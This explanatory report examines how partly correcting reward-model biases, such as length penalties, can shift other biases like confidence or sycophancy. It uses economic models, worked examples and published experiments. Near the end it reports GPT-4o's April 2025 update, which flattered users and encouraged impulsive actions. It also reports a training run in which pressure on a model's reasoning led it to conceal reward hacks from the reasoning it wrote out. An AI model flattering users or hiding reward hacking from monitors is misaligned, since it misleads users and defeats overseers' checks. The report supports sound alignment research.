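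Among the common outputs that a reward model scores too high, the most urgent are those that score above the good ones and replace correct work, as the imitation Python code did. Scoring good outputs too low becomes urgent if the policy has no other way to earn the reward. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker fails every answer in some domain, training on that domain cannot teach the policy anything.

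Which errors do the most harm depends on the reference policy, because it determines which outputs are common and which score above average. Suppose the reward model scores agreement with mistaken users too highly. If the reference policy agrees with them once in 10,000 answers, this error may be harmless in a short run. If it agrees in one answer out of five, the error becomes one of the first to correct. The ranking can also change during training. As the average score rises, some overrated outputs no longer exceed it, so those errors become harmless, while outputs that were rare at first may become common.

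## What does economics say about partly correcting an imperfect target?

Employers often pay people for what is easy to count, such as sales or test scores, while wanting something broader. Economists model this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the employer) decides what to pay for and an agent (the worker) then decides where to put effort. In training, the proxy reward corresponds to pay, and changes in the policy correspond to effort. Economists developed these models for people and markets, so the applications to trained policies below are inferences from them.

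### Paying for one task when another goes unmeasured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

In the model, the agent spreads effort over several tasks, and more effort costs the agent more. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. If the principal can measure one of two tasks perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus rate is

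value of the measured task − (value of the other task × effort displaced)

Here, the effort displaced is how much less of the other task the agent does for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 in either task. If a unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best bonus is 0.5, and if it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is zero. If it instead makes other teaching easier and adds half a unit of it, the best bonus is 1.5. Random error in the measure moves the best bonus closer to zero, because agents who dislike risk want compensation for uncertain pay.

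Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a contractor who will do some work without any bonus. The homeowner can measure whether the work is finished on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's effort away from the details, so a fixed wage is best. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, and measuring punctuality more accurately would not help.

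Unlike a worker, a policy has no limited hours to divide between tasks and no aversion to risk, but the KL penalty acts as a cost of effort. For small changes, training on a reward for one quality shifts another quality by their covariance under the reference policy, divided by the penalty's coefficient β. The equivalent of displaced effort is therefore the slope from regressing the unrewarded quality on the rewarded one. If each extra point of completeness goes with half a point less conciseness in the reference policy's answers, training that adds a point of completeness removes about half a point of conciseness. If the two are uncorrelated, conciseness hardly changes at first, whereas a teacher with limited time would neglect anything that earns no bonus.

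In the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate, which fits this pattern. The equivalent of a fixed wage would have been to stop training on those rubrics and keep the original policy.

### The angle between what earns credit and what creates value

George Baker studied how much the principal loses from a distorted measure in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). In the earlier model, the agent misdirects effort to situations where it raises the measure more than it raises value. The later paper expresses the distortion as an angle.

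Write d for the list of values that a unit of effort creates in each task, and y for the list of credits that it earns. Both are vectors, so there is an angle between them:

cosine of the angle = (d · y) / (length of d × length of y)

Suppose the tasks don't affect each other and the cost of effort in each is half its square. The agent's efforts are then proportional to y. Surplus is the value created minus the cost of the effort. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that with the best bonus rate and an agent who doesn't mind risk, the share of the highest possible surplus that the principal obtains equals the squared cosine.

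For example, a technician can repair machines or write long service reports. A unit of effort on repairs is worth 1, and reports are worth nothing. In this table, the size of the error is the length of the vector y − d.

| Measure | Credit for repairs | Credit for reports | Size of the error | Angle | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2.24 | 45° | 50% |
| Both credits halved | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 45° | 50% |
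| Credit for reports halved | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 27° | 80% |

Halving both credits removes more than half of the error but does not make the measure more useful, because the technician still divides effort equally. The best bonus rate doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and an employer who keeps the old rate gets only 37.5% of the possible surplus. Halving only the credit for reports leaves a larger error but makes the measure much more useful.

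Budde points out that the relevant angle is between the actions the measure induces and the best actions, and that this angle also depends on the agent's costs. If writing reports makes repairs easier, some report writing is worthwhile. In Budde's example of such a case, a measure that gives equal credit for a valuable task and one that is worthless in itself achieves 75% of the possible surplus instead of 50%.

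For a policy, the costs depend on which features already occur together in the reference policy's outputs. The KL penalty is approximately a quadratic cost for small changes, and putting it into Budde's formula turns the cosine into the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward across the reference policy's outputs. If quality and length are independent and have equal variance, a reward model that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. If quality and length instead have a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 0.87, and its square is again 75%.

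If only the true reward matters and not the surplus, the share of the ideal gain achieved under a fixed KL budget equals the correlation rather than its square. A correction that only rescales the scores does not change that share.

This rule is exact when both rewards are normally distributed, but it can fail badly when rare outputs have large errors. In an earlier example, the reward model was perfect except that it added a bonus of 10 standard deviations to one output in 1,000. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.95, yet selecting the best of 3,000 draws achieved only about a quarter of the ideal gain. Paid workers can also find such loopholes, so economists test for distortion by checking whether a measure tracks value less closely once it affects pay.

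### Adding a second measure

Feltham and Xie (1994), in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations*, extended the model to several measures. The agent responds to a weighted sum of the measures, so the principal can choose weights that bring the combined credits closer to the true values. Suppose one measure gives the technician a credit of 1 each for repairs and reports, and another gives a credit of 1 for reports alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a credit for repairs only, which is what the employer wants. With ten tasks, two measures usually cannot match the true values as closely.

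A second measure also adds noise. With d and y as before, and an agent who dislikes risk, the share of the possible surplus becomes

(d · y)² / [(d · d) × (y · y + risk aversion × noise variance)]

Suppose each measure has an independent random error with variance 1 and the risk aversion coefficient is also 1. If the employer subtracts none of the second measure, it gets 33% of the possible surplus. Subtracting all of it removes the distortion but doubles the noise variance, and the share is still 33%. Subtracting half of it raises the share to 40%, the most that any weight can achieve.

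Errors that change randomly each time a reward source scores an output do not create this trade-off for a policy trained to the optimum. But developers often correct a reward model with a second learned model, such as one that estimates how confident an answer sounds, whose errors are fixed for each output. If the errors in the example are of this type, and both features vary by one standard deviation, the variance of the errors enters the squared correlation in the same place as the risk term above. The corrected reward's correlation with the true reward is then 0.58 if none of the estimated bias is subtracted, 0.63 if half is, and 0.58 if all of it is. A partial correction can therefore work better than a full one when the estimate of the bias is noisy.

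### The theorem of the second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one of the conditions for an ideal economic outcome cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions is generally no longer the best policy.

Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, quotes Lancaster's summary of an example with three sectors. One is competitive, one is a monopoly the government cannot change, and one is a monopoly it regulates. Ideally, every price would equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But because the unregulated monopoly charges more than its marginal cost, the regulator should generally set a price above marginal cost too. Otherwise people would buy too much from the regulated sector and too little from the unregulated monopoly.

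Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, calculated the size of the effect in a model with three equally important goods. If one good has a fixed tax of 10% and another is untaxed, the best tax on the third is 4.6%. Cutting a 9% tax on the third good to 4.6% therefore helps, but abolishing it makes people worse off than leaving it at 9%. Abolishing the tax helps only if it was above 9.6%. If the fixed tax is 100%, this threshold rises to 61%.

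The same effect can occur in a reward model. In the antibiotics example from the first section, the undeserved length bonus kept the padded but correct answer ahead of the harmful one. Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.5.

| Reward model | Average true reward after training |
|---|---|
| All biases at full strength | 1.20 |
| Length bonus removed | 0.73 |
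| Length bonus doubled | 1.68 |
| All errors halved | 1.69 |
| No errors | 1.90 |

Doubling the length bonus works here only because the example contains no long answer that agrees with the user. A real policy could learn to write such an answer, which would receive every undeserved bonus at once. Experiments with a length penalty therefore need to measure other biases as well as length.

The theorem's conclusion does not always hold. Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that when one condition can't be met, the others still apply only if both the value function and the constraint are separable. Roughly, this means that each feature's contribution can be calculated without knowing the others. Wiens argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2020) that the mathematics is not specific to economics.

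For a policy trained at a fixed β, a similar condition is that the features are independent in the reference policy's outputs and both rewards are sums of separate contributions from each feature. Training then affects each feature separately, so removing one bias always improves the KL-penalized objective, whatever the other biases are. Under a fixed KL budget, the features are no longer separate. If a length bias is removed, for example, the policy can use the KL it no longer uses on length to change another feature.

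Developers may not know whether their reward model's biases interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers in a similar position should follow the ideal rule in any market they can control, since they have no reason to deviate in one direction rather than the other. Lipsey replied that Ng's assumptions favor keeping the current policy, whatever it is, because Ng assumes that welfare falls more and more steeply with distance from the best policy. A small step in the wrong direction then loses more than an equal step in the right direction gains. Lipsey also rejected this assumption, because a high tax on peanuts cannot drive a whole country's welfare to zero, so the decline must level off somewhere. Without the assumption, there is no general reason to prefer either following the ideal rule or keeping the current policy.

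The curves for policies can also flatten. In the earlier two-answer example, a correction had little effect under strong optimization until it was large enough to change which answer scored higher. Neither Ng's rule nor the status quo is a safe default in such a case, so developers need to test how a correction affects a trained policy.

### When biases offset each other

A reward model's biases can also cancel out on the same output. Suppose it gives extra points for length but takes points off for caveats. Careful answers tend to be long and include caveats, so their total error may be small. If developers remove only the length bonus, the model will score these answers too low.

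For small errors, the loss in the KL-penalized objective is proportional to the variance of the total error. Write e₁ for the bias that developers remove and e₂ for the one that remains. Removing e₁ changes the variance from Var(e₁ + e₂) to Var(e₂), so it makes the policy worse if

Cov(e₁, e₂) < −Var(e₁)/2

Removing e₁ increases the loss if e₂ falls, on average, by more than half a point for each point that e₁ rises. If both biases have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.8, the total error has a variance of 0.4. Removing e₁ raises it to 1, which makes the loss two and a half times as large. Removing 20% of e₁ lowers the variance to 0.36, the minimum that developers can reach without changing e₂. If they can halve both biases, the variance falls to 0.1.

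Shrinking all biases by the same proportion cannot upset the balance between them in this way. But developers usually find biases one at a time, and a bias is harder to notice when another one hides it.

### What comparing twins removes

Labor economists faced a related problem when measuring how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. More able people may stay in school longer and also earn more regardless of their schooling, so a simple comparison may overstate the effect of schooling by including the effect of ability. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so comparing the earnings of twins with different amounts of schooling should remove much of this bias.

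It also removes much of the true variation in schooling, while mistakes in the data remain. Suppose reported schooling is 90% reliable, meaning that mistakes account for 10% of its variance, and that the correlation between twins' reported schooling is 0.75. If the mistakes are independent, then

variance of the difference between twins = 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5

variance due to mistakes = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2

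where the variance of reported schooling among individuals is 1. Mistakes now account for 40% of the variance, so reliability has fallen from 90% to 60%.

Random error in an explanatory variable, unlike random error in an outcome, shrinks the estimated slope by multiplying it by the variable's reliability. Suppose a year of schooling raises earnings by 8% and ability bias adds one percentage point. With a reliability of 0.9, the ordinary estimate is 0.9 × 9%, or 8.1%, which is almost exactly correct because the two biases nearly cancel. The twin estimate removes the ability bias but has a reliability of 0.6, so it is 0.6 × 8%, or 4.8%. This is a much worse estimate, although dividing it by the reliability would now give the correct answer.

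Griliches warned in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling* (1977) that errors in the schooling data can do more damage as researchers control more thoroughly for other influences on earnings. His *Sibling Models and Data in Economics* (1979) concluded that modest errors could explain much of the gap between ordinary estimates and those that compare siblings. *Estimates of the Returns to Schooling From Sibling Data* (1997) found a similar pattern among brothers. Family background seemed to inflate the ordinary estimate by about 25%, but after an adjustment for measurement error, the comparison of brothers was about 25% too low, which left very little overall bias in the ordinary estimate. The data on fathers and sons were more ambiguous.

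The 60% reliability estimate assumes classical errors. *Measurement Error in Schooling* (2011) tested this assumption on data from identical twins and other siblings, and found that classical models fitted about as well as more flexible ones.

Correcting for these errors still does not guarantee a good estimate. Bound and Solon (1998), in *Double Trouble*, ask why one twin stays in school longer than the other. Differences in birth weight between twins are correlated with differences in both schooling and IQ, so differences in ability probably still bias the estimate. Comparing twins may even increase this bias. If it removes three quarters of the variance in schooling but only half of the covariance between schooling and ability, the bias doubles.

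Bound and Solon nevertheless see a use for twin studies. If ability bias always makes estimates too high, the lower of two estimates is a tighter upper limit on the true return. This reasoning requires schooling data that are accurate or corrected for errors. In the example above, the uncorrected twin estimate of 4.8% would be too low to serve as an upper limit.

The same arithmetic applies when developers subtract the effect of length from a reward model's scores. Suppose length accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores, other aspects of quality for 15% and fixed, unrelated errors for 10%. After the subtraction, errors account for 40% of the remaining variance. If none of the points for length were deserved, the subtraction still raises the scores' correlation with the true reward from 0.39 to 0.77. But if more than a fifth of each point was deserved, because longer answers are somewhat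 better, removing the whole length effect lowers the correlation. Developers would then do better to remove only the undeserved part, if they can estimate it.

Unlike developers, economists want the slope itself, so shrinkage alone biases their estimate. Developers can undo uniform shrinkage by lowering β, but this doesn't undo the larger share of errors, because stronger optimization also increases the errors' influence.

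### Replacing health costs with health needs

Partly correcting a target worked well in a study of American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined commercial software that selected patients for extra help with complex medical needs, using predicted health costs as a stand-in for need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Among patients who qualified automatically because their scores were in the top 3%, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

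The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data but with different targets. When the target was total cost, 14% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 27%.

They then worked with the software's manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758, removing 84% of the bias by this measure.

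In Baker's terms, the new target changed the direction of the scores, not just their scale. Lowering every predicted cost by the same percentage would have left the ranking of patients, and therefore the selection, unchanged.

The remaining bias may be larger or smaller than 16%, because the number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy for need. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The software also ranked a fixed set of patients, who did not change in response to their scores, much as best-of-n sampling ranks a fixed set of outputs. But a policy trained on a corrected reward can learn to produce more of the outputs that the remaining bias favors.

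## What happens to the other biases when one is removed?

Correcting one bias in a reward model can increase, decrease or not change the effect of the other biases on the trained policy. Which of these happens depends on how hard developers optimize against the corrected scores and on which features tend to occur together in the reference policy's outputs.

### An example with three features

Suppose outputs vary in length, confidence and quality. Under the reference policy, these features are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only quality has true value. An increase of one standard deviation raises the reward model's score by 2 points for length, 1 for confidence and 1 for quality.

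Training to the optimum shifts the average of each feature by its points divided by β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts:

KL divergence = (2² + 1² + 1²) / (2β²) = 3/β²

With a KL budget of 8 nats, β is 0.61. The average output is 3.27 standard deviations longer than before training, but only 1.63 standard deviations better. Training against a perfect reward model with the same budget would have raised quality by 4 standard deviations.

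Now suppose developers reduce the points for length. They can keep the KL budget at 8 nats or keep β at 0.61.

| Points for length | Length, 8 nats | Confidence and quality (each), 8 nats | Length, β = 0.61 | Confidence and quality (each), β = 0.61 | KL divergence, β = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (uncorrected) | 3.27 | 1.63 | 3.27 | 1.63 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 | 1.63 | 2.7 |
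| −1 (overcorrected) | −2.31 | 2.31 | −1.63 | 1.63 | 4.0 |

Under the uncorrected reward, length uses 5.3 nats of the 8-nat budget. If developers remove the points for length and keep the same budget, those nats go to confidence and quality. Quality and the uncorrected confidence bias both rise by 73%. Halving the points for length produces a bit more than half of this effect. Overcorrecting wastes part of the budget on making answers short.

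With β fixed, confidence does not change. The policy reaches the same quality as before with a third of the KL divergence. Developers who see this may lower β, and confidence will then rise along with quality.

Standard GRPO makes this adjustment automatically because it divides the scores by their standard deviation, which here falls from 2.45 to 1.41. In this example, the division makes the KL divergence the same regardless of the point values, so the results match those for a fixed budget. Lamparth and colleagues describe a version of bias removal that restores the scores' original spread, so that developers can separate the effect of a weaker reward from that of a different one.

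Removing the points for length can raise or lower the true reward, depending on how much confidence reduces it. If each standard deviation of confidence lowers the true reward by half a point, then with the fixed budget, the correction raises the average true reward from 0.82 to 1.41. If confidence lowers it by one and a half points instead, the average falls from −0.82 to −1.41. In both cases, the correction multiplies the combined effect of the remaining features by 1.73.

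Averages also understate the change in extreme outputs. Before training, about one answer in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average in confidence. Training on the uncorrected reward raises the share above that same threshold to 9%, and training on the corrected reward with the same budget raises it to 43%. If only extreme confidence misleads people, the correction makes misleading answers about five times as common.

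### When the features are correlated

Real features are rarely independent. An answer with many caveats is usually longer, and so is one with many bullet points. Lamparth and colleagues analyze a version of the example in which length is correlated with the other features under the reference policy. At a fixed β, removing a payment of a points for length changes the average of any other feature by

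−(correlation with length) × a/β

This is the covariance formula for small errors from an earlier section, and it is exact for normally distributed features.

Under the formula, the second bias can fall or rise. If the reward model rewards length too much (a is positive), correcting this reduces features that are positively correlated with length and increases those that are negatively correlated with it. A length correction could therefore reduce an undeserved bonus for bullet points without a separate fix, but also make answers more confident because they contain fewer caveats. If the reward model rewards length too little, as some newer ones do, correcting the error has the opposite effects.

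The next table adds a correlation between length and confidence to the example. It shows average confidence before and after developers remove the 2 points for length.

| Correlation | Before, β = 0.61 | After, β = 0.61 | Before, 8 nats | After, 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 3.27 | 1.63 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 2.83 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.63 | 0 | 2.83 |

In the last row, the reward model rewards confidence too much from the start, but its bias toward long answers hides this because long answers tend to be less confident. A test of the trained policy would find no excess confidence until developers correct the length bias.

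With a fixed KL budget, the correction reduces confidence only if the correlation is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the reduction due to the correlation cancels the increase due to the freed budget. The threshold depends on how many points the reward model gives for length. If it gave fewer, removing them would free less of the budget.

The correlation between length and confidence also keeps answers long after the reward model stops rewarding length. With a correlation of 0.5 and β at 0.61, answers remain 0.82 standard deviations longer than under the reference policy, because the reward model still rewards confidence. Developers who judge the correction by answer length might conclude that it was too weak and add a length penalty, when the remaining extra length comes from the bias toward confidence.

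Quality can be correlated with length too, even if the extra words have no value in themselves. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and confidence is unrelated to both. At a fixed β, removing the points for length lowers average quality from 2.61 to 1.63, because longer answers tended to be better. With a fixed budget of 8 nats, the same correction raises quality from 2.39 to 2.83. A developer who tests only at the old β could therefore reject a useful correction.

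A correction can also strengthen the reward. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which length adds half a point, two other features add 1 point each, and length has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with them. The reward for length partly offsets the other two, so removing it raises the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2. At a fixed β, the policy then moves further from the reference policy than it did before the correction.

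### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a correction aimed at one feature shifts another spurious feature and fails to improve the true reward. They compare the policies that training would produce with and without the correction, at the same β, and classify the outcomes by how the true reward and the untargeted spurious features change.

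| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definitions of contaminated success and harmful substitution count decreases in another spurious feature as well as increases, although the names suggest that any change is bad. In the simulated examples of both outcomes, the two spurious features have a correlation of 0.5, and the second feature falls by 0.16 standard deviations. A correction that reduces two biases and improves quality would thus count as a contaminated success, so developers need to know the direction of the change as well as the label.

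The "no effect" label can also mislead. In the three-feature example at a fixed β, removing the points for length shortens answers from 3.27 standard deviations too long to normal length. Quality and confidence don't change, so the correction is labeled "no effect", although readers would probably prefer the shorter answers. If developers then rescale the scores to their original spread, quality and confidence both rise, and the outcome becomes a contaminated success.

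Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature had some real value that the correction removed. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying several strengths between zero and full at the same β. If some intermediate strength gives a higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, they conclude that the correction removed something useful.

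That test can miss a useful partial correction if weakening the correction also changes how far the policy moves. Suppose each standard deviation of length is truly worth half a point, and everything else in the three-feature example stays the same, with independent features. At a fixed β, the true reward falls steadily as developers reduce the 2 points the reward model gives for length. With a fixed budget of 8 nats, the true reward is 3.27 without a correction, 3.46 when they halve the points and 2.83 when they remove them. Halving is the best choice, which is another example of the theorem of the second best. It leaves length with 1 point, twice its true value, but the reward model also over-rewards confidence, and rewarding length leaves less of the budget for confidence.

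The class can also depend on which outputs developers use to estimate the bias. In another simulation, the reward model penalizes extra length in very short answers and rewards it in longer ones. If developers estimate the bias from answers of typical length, they subtract 1 point per standard deviation of length. If the answers they examine are on average 1.5 standard deviations shorter than typical, they estimate the bias at −1.4 points per standard deviation, and subtracting this estimate adds a reward for length. The second spurious feature then rises by 0.21 standard deviations instead of falling by 0.15.

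Lamparth and colleagues point to earlier cases that fit the pattern, including one from image recognition. Li and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that when an image classifier relies on several misleading cues, suppressing one can increase its reliance on another. That setting has no KL penalty or reward, so the pattern does not depend on the details of reinforcement learning.

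### A length penalty in real training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in a language model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with GRPO against a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score (a token is a word or part of a word). They ran each version with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, with β at 0.02.

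As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative. AUROC, the chance that a right answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 would mean that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

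Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, did not change. There was also no statistically significant change in sycophancy, measured by how often the model flipped its answer.

Training without the penalty did not change confidence, AUROC or TriviaQA accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the changes in the other runs. That conclusion seems safe for this model and this reward model, given four runs at each penalty strength and a 15-point drop in accuracy.

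It is less clear how the length penalty raised confidence. In the three-feature example with independent features, a reward model that over-rewards confidence makes the policy more confident even before developers correct the length bias. Here, training without the penalty did not raise confidence, so the freed-budget explanation doesn't fit very well, unless a preference for longer answers had been hiding the effect. A correlation between length and caveats fits better. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them directly, and Lamparth and colleagues expect length penalties to discourage hedging.

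The penalty may also have overcorrected for length bias. The researchers used penalties of fixed size instead of matching them to the reward model's measured length bias. They also note that the developers of some recent reward models, including this one, had already curated the training data to counter that bias. If little of it was left, the experiment resembles the last row of the first table, where developers overcorrect.

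### Does brevity itself lower accuracy?

A simpler explanation for the lost accuracy is that a small model may recall a fact more reliably if it first writes down related facts, and a penalty on every token discourages this. Answering a multiple-choice question does not require such writing, which would explain why MMLU accuracy held up. If this is right, accuracy would have fallen even if the model had not become more confident, and the cause would be an overly strong length penalty rather than a bias that moved elsewhere.

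One reason to doubt that brevity lowered accuracy is that the answer to a trivia question is often just a name or a date, and the average response shrank by only a sixth. But responses to some kinds of questions may have shrunk much more. The rise in confidence is a poor explanation for the fall in accuracy, because stating 84% confidence instead of 80% doesn't make a right answer wrong. Something else must have made the answers worse, and brevity is the most obvious candidate.

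Shorter answers do not explain the model's confidence, however. With the strongest penalty, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points, which should have made it less confident, but its stated confidence rose by 4 points. Its confidence therefore exceeded its accuracy by 43 points, up from 24 without the penalty. The most plausible reading is that the penalty reduced accuracy mainly by shortening answers, and also removed some of the signs of doubt that would have warned a reader.

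A direct test would be to prompt the model trained without a penalty to answer as briefly as the penalized model does. If its accuracy also fell to about 41%, brevity would be enough to explain the loss. Prompting the penalized model for longer answers would show whether the loss is reversible.

The definition of harmful substitution requires only that another spurious feature changes and that the true reward falls, whatever the cause. Both happened, if trivia accuracy is a fair stand-in for the true reward. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If brevity lowered accuracy, developers should weaken the penalty. If the reward model rewards confidence too much, they should correct that as well.

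### How length and sycophancy go together

The correlation formula is useful only if developers know how features occur together in real outputs. Lamparth and colleagues measured this for length and sycophancy. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, keeping only those where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eight language models had written 14,375 open-ended responses to these posts, and an AI judge labeled whether each response took the poster's side.

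Responses that sided with the writer were 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for differences between models and posts (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, responses whose verdict sided with the writer were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval just included zero. The link between length and sycophancy therefore depends on how one measures sycophancy. It also depends on who judges, since Lamparth and colleagues report that its direction reverses where human and AI judges disagree.

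In the AI judge's labels, shorter responses side with the writer more often, which suggests that a length correction would make a policy more sycophantic. The training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but the two results are compatible if the effect is small. The penalty shortened responses by 34 tokens, or roughly 136 characters. If half of the responses side with the writer and their length has a standard deviation of 500 characters, then by the covariance formula this cut would raise the share that side with the writer by only 1.7 percentage points, which four runs could easily miss. The two studies also measured different behavior, because the labels record whether a response sides with someone in a quarrel, while the training experiment tested whether the policy changes an answer.

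A stronger correction would have a larger effect. If developers shortened responses by 500 characters, the same calculation would give an increase of about 6 points.

### Cases at OpenAI and Google

Adding a reward can disturb the balance between biases as easily as removing one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

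The new signal was informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a useful signal to a reward can also make it favor flattery. Suppose the original reward gives 1 point for quality and subtracts 0.5 for flattery, while user ratings add 0.5 points for quality and 0.8 for flattery. The combined reward gives 1.5 points for quality and 0.3 for flattery. If the two features are independent, training on the combined reward at the same β improves quality 1.5 times as much, but it encourages flattery instead of discouraging it. A test of overall quality would favor the new reward.

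OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

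This account is OpenAI's early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, and it says the memory feature also made sycophancy worse in some cases. The case is good evidence that changes can pass tests separately and still fail when combined, but weaker evidence that the user ratings were the main cause.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

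## What have debiasing methods achieved in practice?

Published debiasing methods usually remove much of the bias they target, at least on the test their developers chose. There is less evidence that they improve policies, and most of the measured gains are a few percentage points. Length bias has received the most attention, partly because reward models depend heavily on length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that existing reward models achieved.

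### Subtracting the expected score for each length

Huang and colleagues correct a reward model's scores without changing the model. For each response in a large scored batch, they fit a straight line that predicts score from length, using responses of similar length. The closest in length count most. They refit the line several times, giving less weight to responses far from it, and then subtract the predicted score from the actual one. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

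Suppose 400-word responses average 3 points and 100-word responses average 1. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.5 points for a 400-word response that scored 3.5 and 1 point for a 100-word response that scored 2, so the shorter response now ranks higher. This is an improvement only if long responses are no better than short ones on average, which the method assumes.

The correction raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The most length-biased models gained the most. The correction also brought reward models' rankings of 184 language models closer to human preferences.

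To test the effect on policies, the researchers sampled five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, used the corrected scores to label which responses were better, and trained on these labels with DPO. They tried four combinations of language model and reward model, and the length-controlled win rate improved in all of them. This is how often GPT-4 prefers a policy's responses to a reference model's, after a statistical adjustment for differences in length.

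### Removing a direction from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues intervene inside the reward model. To find a direction for length, they had a language model solve math problems and then rewrite its correct solutions to be much longer. They ran both versions through the reward model and recorded the activations of its last layer, a list of numbers for each response. The average for long solutions minus the average for short ones gives a direction p, which they scale to length one. For a new response with activations h, they remove the part that lies along p:

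corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then computes its score from the corrected activations. In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the activations with weights w, so the correction subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from it. The penalty depends on how the reward model represents wordiness rather than on a word count.

To measure the remaining bias, the researchers tested how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, once with a concise correct answer and once with a wordy one. This table shows the accuracy with wordy answers minus the accuracy with concise ones, in percentage points. The difference would be zero without length bias.

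| Reward model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The correction removed at least about three quarters of the gap in four reward models, but only about a quarter in Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, identified 84% of the wordy correct answers before the correction and 47% after it. The second figure is no better than guessing, so its apparent skill had come entirely from length.

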